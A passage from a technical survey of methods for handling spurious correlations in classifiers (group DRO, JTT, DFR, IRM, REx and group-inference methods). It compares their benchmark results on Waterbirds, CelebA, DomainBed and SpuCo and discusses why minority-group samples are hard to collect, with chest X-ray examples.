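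Their own method also changes the weights of individual samples within each group, so it can give more weight to the blond men without doing the same for the dark-haired women in their group. It reached 82.9% with the mismatched CelebA groups and 45.1% with the clustered tweets. Both results were worse than with the correct groups but much better than those of ordinary group DRO.

### Just Train Twice

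Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, and someone must first suspect that the background matters. Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for minority samples among the mistakes of an ordinary network. It trains a network briefly by ERM, collects the training samples that this network misclassifies, and trains a new network with those samples repeated several times. JTT needs group labels only in the validation set, where they help to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the samples.

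Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a formula that shows when this works. Let ρ be the probability that the spurious feature matches the label, and suppose the initial network predicts whatever the spurious feature indicates, except with a small probability ε. The minority share among its errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

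Minority samples make up 72% of the network's errors when ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02. Out of 1,000 training samples, the network misclassifies 49 of the 50 minority samples and 19 of the 950 majority samples. Counting each of these 68 misclassified samples 20 times in the second training raises the minority's share of the data from 5% to 43%.

The result depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.10, only 32% of the errors come from the minority, and most of the extra weight goes to difficult majority samples. The Waterbirds network that You and colleagues trained falls in between, since its training accuracies imply about 113 minority errors and 120 majority errors. The initial training also has to be short, because a network that has fitted every sample makes no errors to collect.

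Just Train Twice (JTT) can lose its benefit when its settings are chosen without group labels. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) cites published CelebA results in which JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them, which is below the 44.6% listed for standard training (ERM). JTT therefore still needs group labels, but only for the validation set, which is smaller than the training set.

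### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) starts from the observation that a network trained by ERM may still compute features of the bird, even if its final layer relies mostly on features of the background. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM in the usual way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the network turns each image into a fixed list of numbers.
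3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to held-out images in which every group has equal weight.

The new layer is a linear classifier, so fitting it takes little computation. DFR needs group labels only in the validation set. It uses them in training, whereas JTT uses them only to choose settings. A balanced sample of the Waterbirds validation set contains 532 images, 133 from each group.

When the balanced sample is small, the result depends on which images it contains. Luo and colleagues fitted the last layer once, to a single balanced sample of 728 CelebA images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%, compared with the published 88.3% for DFR. They attribute part of the difference to the standard DFR procedure, which draws several balanced samples and penalises large coefficients.

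The held-out data matter as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, kept a network's features fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set:

| | Smallest training group | Refitted on training data | Refitted on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 87.6% | 89.4% |

They attribute the Waterbirds gap to the small number of minority images in the training data. Memorisation may also contribute, because the network had already trained on those 56 images and its features for them may not be typical of its features for new images of waterbirds on land.

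Retraining the last layer cannot recover a core feature that the frozen part of the network does not compute. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main limitation of its method, which also refits only the last layer. If the features are too poor, the rest of the network needs more training, which removes most of the saving in computation.

### Penalties for differences between environments

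Invariance methods use environment labels, so nobody has to name the spurious feature or label it. The methods assume that the relation between core feature and label is the same in every environment, while the spurious correlation varies. If R_e(f) is the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in its practical form minimises

sum over e of R_e(f) + λ · sum over e of [d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1]²

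The number w multiplies the model's output. If the derivative at w = 1 is not zero, making all outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that environment, so the model is not at its best there. The penalty is zero only when no such rescaling would help to first order in any environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) uses a different penalty, the variance of the losses across environments:

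sum over e of R_e(f) + λ · variance over e of R_e(f)

The earlier example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂ shows how the penalties differ. Using squared error as the loss, we compare predicting Y from X₁ with coefficient 1 to predicting Y from X₂ with coefficient 0.968, the best coefficient for X₂ alone on the pooled data.

| | Prediction from X₁ | Prediction from X₂ |
|---|---|---|
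| Loss in the two environments | 10 and 20 | 0.957 and 0.978 |
| Derivative in the two environments | 0 and 0 | +0.62 and −0.62 |
| IRM penalty | 0 | 0.78 |
| REx penalty | 25 | 0.0001 |

The best coefficient on X₂ differs between the environments, so the pooled coefficient is slightly too large in one and too small in the other. IRM penalises this mismatch, and between these two rules it selects X₁ when λ is above about 36. REx selects X₂ for any λ, because Y is noisier in one environment, which makes the losses for X₁ unequal even though the rule is the same. REx is therefore a poor choice when some environments are inherently harder to predict.

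REx is closely related to group DRO. Wang and colleagues show that with two environments, the larger loss equals the average loss plus the square root of the variance. For X₁, this is 15 + 5 = 20. A strong REx penalty therefore lowers the worst environment's loss relative to the average, much as group DRO does with the worst group.

The early evidence for IRM came from an experiment with coloured digits. Colour predicted the label in two training environments, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. In the original results, which Wang and colleagues quote, test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM. The experimenters had created the environments themselves and knew that the strength of the correlation differed between them.

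### Methods that infer the groups

Several methods from 2026 try to replace group labels with a signal in the data or in the network's behaviour. SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses clusters of similar images. It passes the training images through CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and clusters the resulting features within each class. A visually prominent spurious feature such as the background tends to separate the clusters. SAGE then fine-tunes an image generator to imitate each cluster, and produces two sets of artificial images:

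- a training set with extra images from the rare clusters
- a balanced set for refitting the last layer, as in DFR.

Most of the gain comes from refitting the last layer on the balanced set of artificial images. Adding only the artificial training images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Refitting without those extra training images gave up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA.

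ProME, from Wang and colleagues, measures how typical each image is of its class. After brief ordinary training, it averages the features of all images in each class to form a prototype. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. A waterbird on land should have a low margin if the network mainly represents backgrounds. ProME splits the training set at the median margin, treats the halves as two environments, and applies both the IRM and REx penalties. It then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels.

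Splitting the training data at the median margin isolates the minority poorly. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images belong to the minority, so they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. ProME reports worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but the inferred environments seem to contribute little. Across four versions of the first stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was replaced and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The version without the invariance penalty reached 90.7% after the replacement, slightly more than the corresponding version with it.

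Other methods use the samples that a network misclassifies or on which it has a high loss. Garg and colleagues send misclassified samples to a separate branch of a tree-shaped classifier. That branch received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. Without group labels, the classifier reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. HSFM collects the validation images with the highest loss in each class, then edits the features of a small set of training images until a last layer trained on the edited features does better on those validation images.

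Inferring groups from the data can miss a spurious feature even if it finds a real minority. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) study EIIL, an earlier method that uses a biased model's predictions to split the data into a majority and a minority. They analyse a case with two independent spurious features, one more reliable than the other. The split exposes the more reliable feature, but the other remains equally correlated with the label in both groups, so an invariance penalty does not remove it.

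They also prove that an invariant predictor will still depend on the spurious feature unless the labels occur in the same proportions in every inferred group. EIIL's two groups did not meet this condition on MultiNLI, where the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

Luo and colleagues' comparison from 2026 gives both worst-group and average accuracy. They took the figures for the earlier methods from the original papers.

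| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 90.8% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| DFR | Validation, to fit the last layer | 92.9% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| JTT | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
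| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 93.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% |

All four alternatives have a much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. On Waterbirds, DFR does better than group DRO despite using far fewer group labels. This comparison omits fixed weights, but Wang and colleagues list a version with balanced sampling at 87.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, a little below group DRO on both.

On CelebA the gains come with a loss of average accuracy, from 1.6 points for group DRO to 7.5 for JTT. On Waterbirds the average rises, because half of the test images belong to minority groups and the average is unweighted. Using an unweighted average probably also explains why ERM's is 90.8% here rather than the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reported after weighting the groups by their training shares.

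Small differences between the methods' scores are weak evidence that one method is better, particularly on CelebA. Its test set contains 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, one photograph changes the worst-group score by 0.56 points, and the sampling error of a score near 88% is about 2.4 points. The gap between group DRO and DFR equals one photograph. Differences in training and tuning between the original papers also make the ranking doubtful.

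### The minority samples behind each method

Group DRO cannot compute a loss for a group with no samples, and the fixed weight n/(4n_g) is undefined when n_g is zero. JTT can still collect the samples its initial network misclassifies, but without minority samples in the training data, these are only difficult majority samples.

DFR does not need minority samples in the training set if the validation set has them. The balanced Waterbirds validation set has 599 minority samples, more than twice as many as the whole training set. A random sample of the training data the size of the validation set would contain about 60, including 14 waterbirds on land. The scores of methods that use the validation groups therefore depend partly on this balancing.

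Methods that infer the groups also need some minority images. SAGE generates images only from clusters it has found, and two of the rare Waterbirds clusters it learned to imitate contained 25 training images each. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that samples closer to another class's centre than to their own class's centre belong to the minority. It then averages the mean features of the two groups within each class to cancel the spurious feature. If it finds no minority samples in a class, it leaves that class out of the correction.

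Invariance methods depend on variation between environments. Chen and colleagues prove that if a spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every group, the best predictor under an invariance constraint still uses it. If the correlation is complete in every environment, a model that confidently predicts the label from the background has almost no loss in any of them, so the IRM and REx penalties are both almost zero. If the correlation is stronger in one environment than in another, it is below 100% in at least one of them, and that environment contains minority samples.

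## Do the alternatives really outperform standard training?

In Luo and colleagues' comparison, every alternative to ERM improved worst-group accuracy by at least 13 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA. In other benchmarks, the gains have been much smaller or absent, and some researchers suspect that spurious features harm ERM's performance less in practice than the Waterbirds results suggest.

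### DomainBed

The best-known evidence for ERM comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms, including IRM and group DRO, under equal conditions. Earlier papers had used different networks and datasets. Some did not explain how they chose settings such as the strength of a penalty, so they may have used the test data to choose them.

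Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into several domains (another word for environments). PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets:

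| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. Their version of ERM also outperformed the best published results, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that this came from a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They do not rule out that specialised algorithms could do better, and say that some might also improve with the same techniques.

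*ERM++* (2023) later reported that, with more tuning, ERM outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed and even matched a method that updates the model using test data. The defence of ERM is therefore that many reported gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline, and that tuning ERM helps at least as much as adopting a new objective.

But DomainBed contains little of the problem that group DRO and IRM are meant to solve, in which a familiar feature, such as a background, leads a network to the wrong label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in six of its seven datasets, the domain changes how the images look but is probably unrelated to the correct label. A network trained on photographs may fail on sketches, for example, because the inputs are new. Group DRO also used the domains as its groups, and domains don't necessarily separate majority from minority samples.

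The exception is Colored MNIST, the dataset of coloured digits on which IRM first succeeded. There the result depends on how the settings are chosen:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over the three choices of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% from the original experiment. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST but trails it by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets. These differences nearly cancel in the overall scores, which are 69.2% and 68.9%.

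Held-out images from the training domains are a poor guide for choosing a model because they contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. In the two-cue example, a model that follows the core cue would score 90% on these images and one that follows the spurious cue would score 95%, so the first would be rejected even if an algorithm had found it. Choosing a model by its score on the test domain avoids this problem but requires labelled samples from that domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

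### SpuCo

ERM does much worse on benchmarks built around minority groups. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) introduced one such benchmark, SpuCo, and initially reported that ERM with data augmentation was a strong baseline. It also found that group balancing (equal numbers of samples from every group in each batch) could outperform more complex methods.

An expanded version of the benchmark tests both claims on harder data. Joshi, Xue and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models on five datasets. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used:

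- UrbanCars, which has two classes, several spurious features and eight groups.
- SpuCoAnimals, which has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each with a typical background, and eight groups.
- SpuCoSun, which has four classes of scene, such as residential or recreational, and 16 groups. An image generator added objects to the scenes, and 98.5% of the training images in each class contain that class's usual kind of object.

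For every method, they chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. The worst-group test accuracies for ERM and six of the alternatives were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
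| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data.

ERM has the lowest score on every dataset, and group balancing beats it by anywhere from 8 points on Waterbirds to 41 on SpuCoSun. Group balancing also beats group DRO, despite being simpler, on every dataset except CelebA, possibly because group DRO's constantly changing weights make training harder when there are many groups. PDE, a more complex method, beats group balancing on four of the five datasets, though by only 0.2 points on SpuCoAnimals.

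The CelebA column also shows how much ERM can gain from group labels without training on them. Its worst-group accuracy is 78.7% here, compared with 44.6% in Luo and colleagues' table, probably because Joshi and colleagues selected the ERM model with the best worst-group accuracy and accepted a lower average accuracy (83.4% instead of 95.5%). If researchers used group labels to tune the alternatives but not ERM, they would wrongly attribute part of this gain to the alternatives' training methods.

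Tuning matters a lot for the alternatives too. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave. Some pessimistic findings may therefore be due to poor settings. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the paper that introduced UrbanCars, reported that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on others. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random settings per method and improved the published scores on UrbanCars by 23% on average.

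This search takes a lot of computation for methods that infer the groups, because each new setting requires inferring the groups again and training another model. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 times as much computation as for the other methods. They suggest checking the inferred groups directly against the labelled validation images, since more accurate groups generally led to better worst-group accuracy. Both the search and this check require a labelled validation set.

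*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the images. A high worst-group score therefore shows only that the model is robust to the labelled correlations.

### Wrong labels

Qiao and Low (2024) expected to find an advantage for ERM's rivals, but their results also support ERM. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, they studied what happens when some of the training labels are wrong. Their theory concerns a linear classifier with enough noise features to memorise every sample, much like the one Sagawa and colleagues analysed, except that the core features would separate the classes perfectly if all labels were right.

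As before, the classifier must memorise every sample that a rule gets wrong, and training favours the solution with the smaller norm. Suppose that there are 1,000 samples and the spurious feature matches the true label in 95% of them. The expected number of samples to memorise is then:

| Wrong labels | Using the core features | Using the spurious feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
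| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |

With 10% wrong labels, for example, the spurious rule disagrees with the labels of 45 correctly labelled minority samples and 95 wrongly labelled majority samples. It matches the labels of the other five minority samples because those labels are wrong.

For n samples, a spurious feature that matches the true label with probability γ, and a share η of wrong labels, the difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the spurious solution has a norm no larger than that of the core solution if

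‖w_core‖² − ‖w_sp‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

Here w_core and w_sp are the weights that each solution puts on its own features, leaving out memorisation, and C measures how much weight it takes, on average, to memorise one sample. The core solution needs less memorisation than the spurious one, but wrong labels reduce the difference. If the core features themselves need larger weights, ERM is more likely to settle on the spurious solution.

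IRM, REx and group DRO resist this effect, which helped them learn the core features in synthetic experiments. But when Qiao and Low added wrong labels to real benchmark datasets, they found no clear evidence that these methods did better than ERM. They conjecture that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice. Another possible explanation is that ERM does fail but the alternatives fail too, for instance because the available environments do not reveal which features are spurious.

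### Accuracy on the line

Studies of many models have often found that the models with the highest source accuracy also tend to have the highest target accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. One would expect a different pattern if spurious correlations were a serious problem in practice, because some models would do well on the source by exploiting them and then do badly on the target.

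Miller and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2021. For every model f in the comparison,

|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. If ε is small, the models lie close to a straight line after this conversion. The line slopes upwards if a is positive and downwards if a is negative.

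An upward line is limited evidence against spurious correlations, because it shows how the models rank, not how accurate they are. Terra Incognita has a strong upward trend, but ERM's accuracy at unseen camera locations in DomainBed was only 47.2%. All the models might rely on the same spurious feature to a similar degree and differ mainly in how well they use the core features.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, raise another objection, which is that the pattern can be a product of averaging. An invented example with three models shows how:

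| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 600 target images where the spurious feature helps | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 400 target images where it misleads | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| All 1,000 target images | 60% | 67% | 74% |

Model C scores best on the target as a whole, but it is the worst choice for 40% of the images. Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that the overall correlation can be weak or negative on some real datasets if the set of models is diverse enough. Salaudeen and colleagues later looked for negative correlations within datasets where the overall trend is positive.

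### OODSelect

Nobody has labelled the misleading images in most real datasets, so Salaudeen and colleagues search for them with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same source data and measure each one's source accuracy.
2. Record which target samples each network classifies correctly.
3. Search for a set of S target samples on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with source accuracy.
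4. Measure that correlation again on networks that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible sets to check them all. OODSelect therefore gives every target sample a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the size of the set close to S.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to seven source and target pairs, using between 710 and 4,200 networks for each. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as negative. The largest sets that met this threshold were:

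| Target data | Target samples | Largest set with a negative correlation | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
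| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 over a selected set of 1,000. PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita all come from DomainBed, so at least some of the datasets behind ERM's good results contain cases where better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy, though PACS has few of them.

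A search this large might find negative correlations even where no spurious feature exists, but several checks make that less likely. Randomly chosen samples kept the strong positive correlation, and the samples that networks most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply collect difficult or mislabelled cases. The correlations also stayed negative when the search used some families of network and the final measurement used others, although their strength changed. If the networks with high source accuracy had merely become more inclined to predict one label, the selected set would probably contain too many patients with the other label, but healthy patients made up 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of the full set.

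The spurious features are harder to identify. One category of abnormality in the lining of the lungs, "Pleural Other", was more common in the selected X-rays than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the proportions of each sex and racial group also differed. These differences describe the patients on whom the trend reverses, but they do not identify the spurious feature the networks relied on. The tumour images come with too little patient information to make even this comparison.

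*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT EECS, at the researchers' university, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That may be true of some models, but the general trend is weaker, since a correlation of −0.60 means that source accuracy accounts for 36% of the variation between models on those patients.

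The study weakens the argument that spurious correlations must be rare because models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy ("accuracy on the line"). It does not show that group DRO, IRM or any other alternative would do better on the selected samples, since it compares networks, not training methods.

### Would scale and diverse data settle it?

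Larger and more varied datasets should help in some cases. In Qiao and Low's inequality, using the core features reduces memorisation by an amount that grows with the dataset size n, and in their simulations more data reduced errors on both majority and minority groups. But the reduction in memorisation is also proportional to 1 − γ, so it shrinks towards zero as the spurious correlation becomes nearly perfect.

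One can argue more generally that even unlimited data from many places would not be enough if the input leaves out an important cause. Suppose a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. Sunshine affects both, but the model has no information about the weather. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream when it is sunny and 10% when it is not. In one town, 80% of the people in shorts are out in the sun, and in another only 20% are.

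- In the sunny town, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of people in shorts buy ice cream.
- In the cloudy town, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% do.
- In the pooled data, with equal numbers from each town, 50% do.

ERM on the pooled data learns to predict 50%, which is wrong in both towns. More data from the same two towns only makes the estimate more precise, and adding a third town shifts it towards that town's weather. The prediction will be right in a new place only if it is as sunny there as in the training data on average. The model would also be a bad guide to increasing ice cream sales, since handing out shorts would not increase them.

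This differs from Waterbirds, where the bird is visible in every picture and one rule is right everywhere. The argument about scale applies when the inputs lack information that any rule would need to have zero error everywhere. It therefore extends the case of the imperfect core feature, and does not show that scale would fail whenever a correlation is spurious.

One reply is that a large network can infer the missing cause, though this works only to the extent that the input contains traces of it. A photograph of someone in shorts may also show sunglasses or sharp shadows. If these reliably indicate the weather, the model can predict 90% in sun and 10% in cloud, and both predictions are right in both towns. Without environment labels or experiments, however, there is no direct way to check whether the network has inferred the right cause or something that merely accompanies it.

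Another reply is that models trained on large amounts of text could learn about causation from it. People have written a great deal about what causes what and how correlation differs from causation, and predicting such text well requires some knowledge of both. Most people also learn that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it, without running a trial. A model could therefore learn both the correlation between shorts and ice cream and the explanation for it. It is unclear whether the model would use the explanation when the two lead to different predictions, since it could describe a causal relation correctly and still not use it.

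The evidence on pretrained vision models is limited and mixed. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further on the source data. The models' accuracies on the source data and on the OODSelect samples were positively correlated, with coefficients from at least 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models weren't trained specifically on either set, so neither is their source distribution. Alternatively, they may have seen both, because many of the datasets are public. The samples were also selected to expose weaknesses in networks trained on one particular source, and a model trained differently may have different weaknesses.

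Joshi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used ERM to train a pretrained CLIP network on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. Worst-group accuracies were 39.0% and 29.3%, respectively. Broad pretraining did not stop the network from learning a strong new spurious correlation from the later training data. That network was a ResNet-50, which is small by current standards, so larger models may behave differently.

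### Where the disagreement comes from

The choice of benchmark explains much of the dispute. ERM can match IRM on unfamiliar sketches and still do worse than group balancing when a familiar object appears in a scene where it is rarely found. DomainBed's average is weak evidence about performance on minority groups because only one of its seven datasets was built around a misleading feature.

Model selection explains another part of the published gains. IRM has a large lead on Colored MNIST only when labelled target data are available, and most of the alternatives in SpuCo either used group labels in training or were tuned extensively on a labelled validation set. Someone without such labels cannot expect the same gains.

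The two sides also measure success differently. On SpuCoSun, group balancing raises worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 69.9%, but average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, falls from 96.0% to 79.1%. A user whose future data will look like the training data would therefore lose about 17 points of average accuracy by switching. Switching raises average accuracy only if the spurious feature is misleading often enough in the target data. In the two-cue example, the threshold is 10% of cases.

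The remaining question is how often real targets contain that many misleading cases. Qiao and Low's conjecture implies that they rarely do. OODSelect found large sets of such cases in several datasets, but it was designed to look for them, and the datasets are not a representative sample of the settings in which people use classifiers.

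## Why are minority-group samples hard to collect?

Group balancing, group DRO and DFR all need minority samples, either for training or for a labelled validation set. In Waterbirds, such samples could be made by pasting gulls onto forests. People who work with real photographs or medical images have to find minority samples, which can be missing from a dataset because of when and where the data were collected.

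### Rare, absent, unlabelled and unrecognised samples

Minority samples can be unavailable in four senses:

| | Example with birds | What the collector lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 56 of 4,795 photographs show a waterbird on land | Enough samples |
| Absent | No photograph shows a waterbird on land | Any samples |
| Unlabelled | Some do, but nobody has recorded the backgrounds | Group labels |
| Unrecognised | Some do, but nobody suspects that backgrounds matter | A reason to record them |

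*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on spurious correlations has mostly dealt with rare samples, which a method can repeat or give more weight.

Missing samples are easy to overlook. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of coloured digits with two digits and three colours, in which every 2 is purple and every 4 is green or red. Counting the digits and colours separately would not reveal the gap, because only certain combinations are missing. The paper's real-world example is pregnant women, whom clinical trials often exclude for safety reasons.

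It can also be hard to tell whether a group is absent or just rare. If a group's share of the source distribution is p, a random sample of N images contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. So if a random sample of 4,795 images contained no waterbirds on land, their true share could still be as high as 0.063%.

### Data recorded at the wrong time

In the pneumothorax example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, positive images without a drain are scarce partly because of when X-rays are taken. Doctors may take one X-ray to find the collapsed lung, insert a drain, and take several more to follow the recovery. All the images in which the lung is still collapsed count as pneumothorax, but a diagnostic classifier has to work on the first one. A patient with one X-ray before the drain and four after it, all showing a collapsed lung, would contribute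 four positive images with a drain and only one without.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the ChestX-ray14 test set had a drain. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels do not distinguish treated from untreated cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the labels were taken from radiology reports without checking each image, and that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment.

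Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a network trained on this collection ranked the images. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

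If all three comparisons had used the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two AUCs, about 0.91. The comparisons must therefore have differed somehow, but the gap between treated and untreated cases is still large. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

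Untreated cases might also be harder to detect for other reasons, such as when the lung has collapsed only slightly. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides separate evidence that networks use the drain. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and drains are also more common in one sex. The performance gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the experimenters balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain accounts for a large part of the gap.

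The other minority group is patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, for instance because the lung has expanded again and the drain is still in place. This state may be brief, so few X-rays would capture it. *Slicing Through Bias* had no drain annotations for the negative images in ChestX-ray14, so it could not examine this group there.

Sometimes the event that would break a correlation has not happened yet. Before doctors could restart a heart, a stopped heart was a reliable sign of death, and no dataset from that period would have included a patient who recovered. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments can leave unfamiliar traces in medical images and make existing labels obsolete at any time. Similarly, some situations will arise only once AI systems are more capable than the ones that supplied the training data.

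Some benchmarks imitate this problem by splitting the data by year. One is FMoW, a dataset of satellite images labeled by land use, which is part of the WILDS collection of distribution-shift benchmarks. A model trains on older images and is tested on newer ones. In practice, someone training a model on the older images could not have obtained the newer ones because they did not exist yet.

Labels can also arrive much later than the inputs. If a model predicts whether a cancer will return within five years, a scan taken today cannot get a negative label until five years have passed. Meanwhile, the hospital may buy new scanners or change its treatment. It will then have plenty of recent images, but only patients scanned before the change will have complete labels.

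### Data recorded in the wrong places

A fixed wildlife camera always photographs the same scene, so each background appears only with the species that live nearby. If only one camera in the training set ever photographs foxes, its background is enough to identify a fox. Foxes also appear against other backgrounds, but in places where nobody has put a camera. These missing combinations may partly explain ERM's low accuracy at unseen camera locations in Terra Incognita, but new locations also differ in vegetation and lighting.

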